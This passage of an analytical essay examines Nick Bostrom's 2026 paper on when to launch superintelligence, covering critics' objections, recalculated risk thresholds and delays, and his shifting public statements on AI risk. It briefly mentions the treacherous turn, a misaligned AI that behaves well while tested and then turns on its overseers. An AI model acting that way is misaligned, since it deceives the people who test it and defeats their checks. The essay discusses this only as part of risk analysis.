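Kulveit also thought the comparison with surgery left out the patient's right to decide, as if a planner would choose the date for everyone. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom put this objection most forcefully, calling Bostrom's silence about consent a sign of a "shockingly elitist mindset". In a 2025 paper, he had insisted that building superintelligence requires informed consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he demands the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He guesses that an average person would refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030.

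Bostrom partly addressed this in his reply to Kulveit. He wrote that patients make the final decision about surgery but still benefit when someone works out the odds for them, and that one can do the same for AI without settling who ought to decide. He expected the real decision to come from processes that are not the most legitimate ones possible, so he was more interested in how people might nudge it. This is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but it leaves unclear whether he thinks a company or government may launch without asking anyone.

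One problem with Haggstrom's demand is that it requires consent for launching but not for waiting. An old man who would gladly take the risk has not agreed to die during a twenty-year delay. Bostrom denies that waiting is a safe default, so his dispute with his critics is close to a dispute over which choice needs consent. Haggstrom also offers no survey to support his guess about the average person.

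Haggstrom also charges that Bostrom's statement of limits works as "a kind of deniability clause". He predicted that Bostrom, if challenged, would say that the recommendations were not his own and that he had only calculated what follows from one moral view. Bostrom told Kulveit something very similar. Haggstrom thinks scholars are responsible for which question they answer first, especially if superintelligence might arrive before they get to the second. He dreads policymakers reading the paper.

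He does make one result sound worse than it is, writing that Bostrom sometimes recommends an immediate launch at a 95% risk of doom. In Bostrom's tables, this happens only when safety work achieves nothing, so waiting would never make the launch safer.

Kulveit likewise expected people to cite the paper in support of a vague sense that speeding up is good, then retreat to its technical assumptions when challenged. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. He said it also happened with much of his other work, and that he had no comparative advantage as an "on message" communicator. His reply was candid, but he could have added a sentence about future generations to his conclusions without being especially good at communication.

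### A certain massacre or a shared risk

In footnote 21, Bostrom wrote that P(doom) could also be taken as the expected fraction of the population that dies at launch. One reader thought this undermined much of the argument. In the reader's example, a launch is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and gives the remaining 3% a life of 1,400 years. The average is 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people have now, so Bostrom's simplest calculation favors the launch. Nearly everyone would call it an atrocity. But a 97% chance that everybody dies is even worse if humanity's future matters at all, because the survivors of the massacre could have children. The reader concluded that anyone who rejects the massacre should reject the shared risk too.

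Bostrom denied that the calculation makes a 97% risk acceptable. He also gave two reasons for treating the cases differently. Killing people may be worse than allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences are equally bad. And a lottery leaves some people with vastly longer lives than others, which many egalitarians object to even if everyone had the same chance of winning.

The second reason is a good one for thinking a shared risk is less bad than a massacre, but it doesn't show that the shared risk is acceptable. The first reason counts against Bostrom's argument. If it matters morally whether someone kills, it should also matter to developers who launch a system they think may well kill everyone, and the model doesn't account for this. The reader noted that Bostrom's later models also allow large risks. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, launching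 is the better choice under the basic timing model when the risk is still 32%.

The same reader suspected that the launch date might never come, because people who repeated the calculation a year later would again have 40 years to live and would again choose the same delay. This worry is mistaken because the risk falls while they wait. If the risk starts at 50%, the planned wait is 9.4 years, and progress cuts the risk by 10% in the first year, then after that year the risk is 45% and the best remaining delay is 8.4 years.

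### Fates worse than death

A reader called cousin_it objected that Bostrom compares ordinary life, long life and death but leaves out outcomes worse than death. Cousin_it argued that if powerful people align AI with themselves alone, they may keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another reader replied that masters would have no economic use for servants once machines did everything better. Cousin_it answered that powerful people also enjoy dominating others.

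One reader thought Bostrom had deliberately set aside fates worse than death as too exotic. Another objected that such fates happen every day, and that medicine able to keep people alive for centuries would also allow someone to torment them for centuries. Bostrom did not join this exchange. His model excludes such fates by assuming that a failed launch kills people at once and that life after a successful launch always has positive value.

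Even a small chance of such an outcome can matter a great deal. As an invented example, suppose it lasts 1,400 years and each year is ten times as bad as an ordinary year is good. If a launch carries a 1% chance of this, the highest acceptable risk of extinction in the now-or-never calculation drops from 97% to 86%. A 5% chance lowers it to 42%, and at about 9% launching is never worthwhile. These figures assume that people who never build superintelligence are safe from tyranny. Bostrom could fairly reply that weaker AI might be enough to make a dictatorship permanent, as he told Read in 2023.

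### Who gets the longer life

The 1,400-year figure also depends on everyone receiving the new medicine. One reader suggested that perhaps only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would get it. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than a day, and the highest acceptable risk of extinction would be roughly 1 in 80,000.

That is an extreme case, but less extreme ones change the average surprisingly little. If half of humanity gets the treatment, the threshold is still 94%, and if a tenth does, it is 77%. But these figures are averages across everyone, and people without access would share the risk of extinction without gaining extra years. By Bostrom's own standard, they should oppose any launch that did not improve their lives in some other way. He acknowledges in the paper that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but leaves that subject outside its scope.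 His 2025 proposal to sell shares in AGI companies worldwide partly addresses this, though owning a share doesn't guarantee treatment.

### Other ways to live longer

Several readers complained that Bostrom had not taken other routes to a long life seriously enough. One pointed out that he models safety progress in great detail but never estimates the chance that medicine will defeat ageing without superintelligence. Another replied, accurately, that he does model falling death rates.

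The missing estimate could greatly lower the now-or-never threshold. If there is a 20% chance that ordinary medicine would give everyone now alive the same 1,400 years, life expectancy without superintelligence is 312 years, and the threshold falls from 97% to 78%. At a 50% chance, it falls to 49%.

A reader called quetzal_rainbow proposed cryonics, which means preserving bodies or brains at very low temperatures in the hope that later technology can revive the people. If it fails, the person is no worse off than any other dead person, and nobody else dies. Another reader thought it absurd to recommend an immediate launch at a 50% risk with 1% safety progress if a later superintelligence could probably recover preserved minds. At those figures, the first year of waiting gains about 8 years of life expectancy and loses 17.5, because some people die before the launch. If a successful superintelligence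 could revive more than about 54% of those who died that year, the gain would exceed the loss.

Bostrom agreed that progress in preserving people or in anti-ageing medicine would justify launching superintelligence later. He thought there was a reasonable chance that preservation methods have been good enough for decades, but almost nobody signs up. Anti-ageing medicine would be easier to spread, but had progressed slowly. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he took as another reason to pause late rather than early. He apologised for having no numbers to offer.

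He added that a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a general breakdown of order could kill much of the present population during a long wait. He wrote that if people could somehow become safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favor "a much slower and more risk-averse pace of AI development". His case for speed therefore depends on how dangerous he thinks the world is without superintelligence, and he has given no estimate of that danger either.

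### Was 1,400 years chosen to get the result?

One reader suspected that Bostrom had picked 1,400 years to make his tables look interesting. The reader claimed that with a million or a billion years, an immediate launch would be best under the model in all but extreme cases. Bostrom admitted that he had chosen the number "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy rises even at high levels of AI risk. He said that an immediate launch would not always be best under his fuller models, which include discounting and risk aversion, even if people lived for a billion years.

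He could have gone further, because the claim is also wrong for the undiscounted timing model. The table assumes safety progress of 10% a year.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best delay from 20% | Best delay from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 10.8 years | 19.5 years |
| 100 years | 60% | 5.2 years | 13.9 years |
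| 200 years | 80% | 2.5 years | 11.2 years |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Unlimited | 100% | 5 months | 9.1 years |

With an unlimited lifespan, people who start at a 50% risk should still wait 9.1 years, compared with 9.4 years in Bostrom's version. A longer life makes it more important both to survive until the launch and for the launch to succeed, and the two effects nearly cancel. Lifespan has a larger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. With a lifespan of 1,400 years, people need at least a 2.9% chance of success to gain from launching, whereas with a million years they need only 0.004%.

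Assuming shorter lifespans changes the best delay much more than assuming longer ones. If superintelligence would raise life expectancy only to 100 years, the best delay starting from a 20% risk is over five years instead of eight months. Critics would have a stronger case arguing that Bostrom's life expectancy figure is too high for most people than that it is too low.

### The list of ways a pause could fail

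One reader dismissed Bostrom's fourteen ways a pause could backfire as mostly strawmen. The reader objected that several of them, such as secret development or rapid hardware progress, describe a failed pause, not the working one the reader wanted. The reader also argued that the world controls nuclear material and chemical weapons without global totalitarianism, and that large data centres are currently no harder to control.

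Bostrom did not respond, but the first complaint misses his point. Nobody can simply choose a successful pause, so anyone who campaigns for one has to consider how it might go wrong. The comparison with nuclear material is stronger, at least while training the most advanced AI takes enormous data centres. The reader also said that a real pause would end only when the world agreed that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. This was meant to be reassuring, but the world might never agree on either, so the pause could last for ever.

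### Supporters and neutral readers

One of the paper's admirers in the same thread, who would go even further than Bostrom in favoring people alive today, praised him for saying, despite a taboo on LessWrong, that a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of people by delaying new medicines. A critic answered that delaying a cure withholds a benefit but does not cause harm. The supporter replied that a government that forces AI companies to stop is like a gunman who keeps a surgeon from operating. When questioned, the supporter admitted that the case for speeding up depended largely on the risk being low. Bostrom makes a bolder claim in his abstract, that even high risks are often worth accepting.

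Another admirer called AI the most promising way out of a period of acute existential risk. Others replied that this is true only if building superintelligence is less dangerous than going several more decades without it, and they doubted that it is.

Some readers defended the moral view without wanting to hurry AI development. One of them objected to Habryka's word "sociopathic", arguing that many sincere altruists think helping existing people matters more than creating new ones. The same reader put the risk of ruin above 50%, a level at which a pause of several years often comes out best in Bostrom's own tables, and thought that releasing an AI that was probably out of control would be discourteous to the cosmic host. Bostrom replied that the host might also mind if humanity never produced a superintelligence.

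Jack Clark gave a mostly neutral summary of the paper in issue 445 of *Import AI*, his newsletter on AI research. Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose chief executive is the policymaker Haggstrom most feared would read the paper. Clark reported Bostrom's doubts about pauses and imagined critics comparing a last-minute pause to catching a falling knife, since grabbing too early hurts and grabbing too late misses. A LessWrong reader similarly compared it to speeding towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the edge.

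Clark's summary also shows that Kulveit and Haggstrom had some reason to worry. Its headline is that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it". It does not mention that Bostrom left out future generations or that he said his analysis did not by itself support any policy.

Tyler Cowen, who had welcomed the 2023 interview with a joke, posted the abstract on Marginal Revolution without giving an opinion. The abstract mentions the "person-affecting stance", but readers who did not know the term could easily have missed what that stance excludes.

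## 2026: what he says has and has not changed

In November 2026, Bostrom told a16z that his underlying views on AI risk had not changed. He had said much the same to Spencer Greenberg in August 2024, so he gave this answer both before and after publishing the paper that alarmed Kulveit and Haggstrom. The later statement deserves a little extra weight because many of a16z's followers would have welcomed a change of mind. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the firm, thinks that slowing AI will lead to deaths.

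But "underlying views" is vague. Someone can halve their estimate of how likely a disaster is and still believe that intelligence does not guarantee good values and that a misaligned superintelligence would be very dangerous. People also tend to misremember their old opinions as closer to their present ones. Bostrom cannot easily check his memory against the record, because *Superintelligence* gives no probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.

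### Interviews in 2025 and 2026

"It's all happening now," Bostrom told the London Standard in 2025. In *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, Al-Sibai (2025) reports that Bostrom was impressed by how fast AI had developed, thought the world seemed to be on track towards AGI, and said some of his ideas were changing as AGI came closer. Headlines are a poor guide to what he believes, since this one about a dire warning appeared the year after Arena Magazine announced that the prophet of doom was getting positive.

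In May 2026 he appeared in Steven Levy's interview for WIRED as a "fretful optimist". An IAI interview from 2019 or earlier has almost the same label in its title, *A Frightened Optimist On The Future of Humanity*, so the newer label doesn't show that he has become milder since he compared humanity to children playing with a bomb. Both labels would suit someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% or at 50%, provided they think that success is possible and would be wonderful.

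The same month, Nicholas Thompson interviewed him for *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Most Interesting Thing in AI. Its producers wrote that Bostrom believes people should keep building AI "even at the risk of annihilation". The wording is theirs, and it could mean either that he rejects a permanent ban or that he rejects any pause. Only the first reading fits what he said elsewhere that year. He told Joe Rogan, in an episode that Shortform dates to 14 July, that a brief slowdown just before superintelligence could make it much safer. This is mild evidence that he did not consider the risk tiny, since a slowdown could not reduce a tiny risk by much.

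### The missing number

Bostrom seems to have published only one probability estimate of his own, in a 2002 paper on existential risks that predates *Superintelligence*. He wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. The figure covers all existential risks together, and he did not say how much of it came from AI. Khatchadourian observed in 2015 that Bostrom "rarely makes concrete predictions", and this has mostly remained true.

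| Date | What Bostrom said about the danger |
|---|---|
| 2002 | The chance of existential disaster from all causes is at least 25% |
| 2014 | Existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of superintelligence |
| 2019 | AI threatens human existence more than climate change does |
| 2023 | AI is more dangerous than most people have realised |
| 2024 | He has not changed his mind since 2014, but still feels "very in the dark" |
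| February 2026 | It is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone |
| November 2026 | His underlying views on AI risk have not changed |

He does not estimate a probability in any of the statements from 2014 onwards. His 2019 remark to Business Insider, which Al-Sibai quotes, is only a ranking, so someone who puts the risk from AI at 5% could agree with it as easily as someone who puts it at 60%. The 20% in his 2014 endnote and the 1% to 99% range in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are inputs to calculations.

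*Superintelligence* contains one clue to how likely Bostrom thought a good or bad outcome was. In the first chapter, he discussed a survey of AI experts that he had carried out with the philosopher Vincent Müller. The respondents gave human-level machine intelligence an 18% chance of turning out extremely badly in the long run, which the survey defined as an existential catastrophe. They gave it a 24% chance of turning out extremely well and a 58% chance of something in between. Bostrom wrote that his own view was more polarised and that he thought an extreme outcome somewhat more likely than a balanced one. This implies that he gave the two extremes more than half of the probability, but he did not say how he divided it between them.

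Even a complete set of numbers would be hard to compare, because the statements are about different probabilities. As an invented example, suppose there is a 90% chance that people ever build superintelligence, a 50% chance that it is misaligned if they do, and a 60% chance that a misaligned one kills everyone. The "risk from AI" could then be 50% (misalignment, given that people build it), 30% (extinction, given that they build it) or 27% (extinction from superintelligence overall). Someone who said 50% in one interview and 27% in another might not have changed their mind.

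### Earlier arrival, and perhaps easier alignment

Bostrom probably expects AI to arrive sooner than he once did, though he calls his views unchanged. The experts in his survey gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of existing by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. He thought a 10% chance that it would still not exist in 2075, or even in 2100, was too low. In 2025 he told the Standard that the world seemed to be on the way there, and one of the main scenarios in his 2026 paper has AGI ready immediately.

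The clearest change in Bostrom's factual beliefs is that he now expects superintelligence sooner. By the reasoning in *Superintelligence*, an earlier arrival gives researchers less time to learn how to control the system, so this change should have raised his estimate of the danger unless something else lowered it.

Progress on alignment might have changed his views. In 2014 he had to reason about machines that nobody had built, whereas researchers can now experiment on capable ones. In his 2026 model, he assumes that there will be a burst of safety progress once AGI is ready and that tests will usually detect dangerous systems, despite his earlier warning about the treacherous turn.

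This looks like greater optimism about learning from experiments, but a modeller might assume the same to keep the mathematics manageable. Expecting alignment work to go quickly is also a reason to wait for it.

### Different beliefs, the same advice

Bostrom's shift from warning about superintelligence to warning about never building it has at least four possible explanations. He may think the danger is smaller, or that it is as large as ever but other people now warn about it enough. He may also have become more afraid of a permanent ban, or come to give more moral weight to people alive today.

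We cannot tell which is right from his advice about timing alone. Suppose a person puts the risk from superintelligence at 20% and expects safety work to remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year. She cares equally about humanity surviving the launch to have its long future and about people now alive getting the 1,400 years that Bostrom's model offers them. If she thinks there is no chance of a permanent ban, his formulas give a best delay of about seven years. The table shows what happens if she changes her mind about one thing at a time.

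| What she changes her mind about | Best delay |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 years |
| She lowers her estimate of the risk from 20% to 12% | 1.6 years |
| She thinks each year of waiting carries a 1% chance of a permanent ban | 1.5 years |
| She gives 90% of the weight to people now alive instead of 50% | 1.5 years |
| She thinks the public is now worried enough | 7 years |

Three different changes lead to almost the same advice, and only one of them concerns how dangerous AI is. The last change doesn't affect when she would launch, but it might well affect what she talks about in interviews. Telling the explanations apart requires looking at what else Bostrom said and when.

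### A lower estimate of the risk

If Bostrom now thought AI was much safer than he used to, he would probably give up some of the premises that made it look dangerous, or say that his earlier warnings were exaggerated. He would also have less reason to want a pause once AGI is ready.

Bostrom's statements mostly suggest that his views have not changed. In 2023, when he first warned about a permanent ban, he still expected a fast takeoff, and in 2024 he said his book had held up well. In 2026 he recommended pausing at the critical stage, and he supported pacing in the a16z interview in which he called his views unchanged.

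This is good evidence against a collapse in his estimate of the risk, but weak evidence against a modest decline. He could have made every one of these statements sincerely even if his estimate had fallen from 40% to 25%, and in the example above even a smaller drop, of eight percentage points, removes most of the delay. His remark that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone and his assumptions about testing would both fit such a decline. Nobody can rule it out unless he publishes an estimate, and even then there would be no estimate from 2014 to compare it with.

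### More public concern

Repeating a warning about a danger is less useful once everyone has heard it. By the estimate Bostrom gave Read, only about five people were once thinking about how to control AI, so a sixth would have increased their number by a fifth. If the group had since grown to 1,000, one more person would increase it by a thousandth, even if the danger were the same.

This explanation fits his stated purposes. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview from his years at Oxford, he said he wrote *Superintelligence* partly to draw attention to the risk. In *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, he told Raskin that "a lot more attention is now being focused on these issues", especially AI. Once the book had achieved that aim, he could reasonably move on to neglected questions. *Deep Utopia* is about one of these, and in 2026 he discussed another with Thompson, how people should treat AI systems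 and whether any are sentient.

It also fits the timing. He began to talk about too much concern in 2023, when the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction made the danger a mainstream subject. A fall in his own estimate of the danger would not account for that timing, since it could have come in any year.

However, satisfaction with the level of public concern does not explain everything. In November 2023 he still thought concern was slightly too low, according to the transcript in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*. And someone who thinks a warning has succeeded would normally just stop giving it. He needed some other reason to warn about the opposite mistake and then calculate that people now alive should often accept high risks.

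### A greater fear of a permanent ban

Bostrom's statements show growing concern about a permanent ban. In 2014 he thought one was almost impossible, and in 2023 he thought it was unlikely but becoming more likely. By 2024 he thought the yearly risk of permanent stagnation might not be that low, and in November 2026 he said he feared that restraints would become entrenched.

He reported these beliefs while he held them, so they are better evidence of whether his views changed than his later claim, made from memory, that his views on AI risk stayed the same. Both could still be true, because the danger of a ban on AI is different from the danger of AI itself. He could have raised his estimate of the risk from a ban without changing his estimate of the risk from AI.

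Bostrom has never put a number on this fear, and how much it could explain depends on that number. Suppose someone cares only about humanity's long-term future, puts the risk from AI at 20% and expects safety work to remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If each year of waiting has a probability s of ending in a permanent ban, the formula for the best delay is the same as in Bostrom's basic model, with s in place of the death rate and no deaths after the launch. She should launch once the risk has fallen to s/(s + r), where r is again about 0.105.

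If the yearly chance of a permanent ban is 0.1%, or about 1% over ten years, the best delay before launch is 29 years. At 1% a year, it is about eight years. It shrinks to a few months only when the yearly chance reaches 2.5%, or about 22% over ten years. Bostrom called a permanent ban unlikely in 2023, which suggests he would put the yearly chance below 2.5%. A growing fear of a ban can therefore explain why he speaks against stopping indefinitely and prefers a pause that competitors will eventually end. But it probably can't explain why launching within months comes out best in so many of his 2026 calculations, because those results depend on whose lives he counted.

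### More moral weight on people alive today

Stephen McAleese asked why Bostrom's emphasis had moved from future people to existing ones. Bostrom's earlier work dealt mostly with future people, but his 2026 paper considers only existing people.

Bostrom could have written the 2026 paper without any change in his values, since he had already concluded in 2003 that concern for existing people favors speed. If he had come to give existing people more weight, one would expect him to have defended the person-affecting view when Habryka attacked it, or to have said that he now found it more plausible, but he did neither.

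In 2026, when governments and companies were arguing about whether to slow down, Bostrom worked out the person-affecting case in detail and put off the impersonal one. He may have thought existing people were overdue for attention after he had written about future people for two decades. A less innocent explanation is that he wanted to influence the debate in favor of building AI and picked the moral view that helps most. He told Kulveit that he was interested in how people might nudge the real decision, which fits either explanation.

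The weight Bostrom gives each theory in his moral parliament could also have changed without his noticing. He has never published these weights. For the person in the example, reducing the weight on people now alive from 90% to 25% lengthens the best delay from a year and a half to about 15 years. Nobody can therefore work out how long Bostrom thinks humanity should wait unless he publishes both his weights and his probability of catastrophe.
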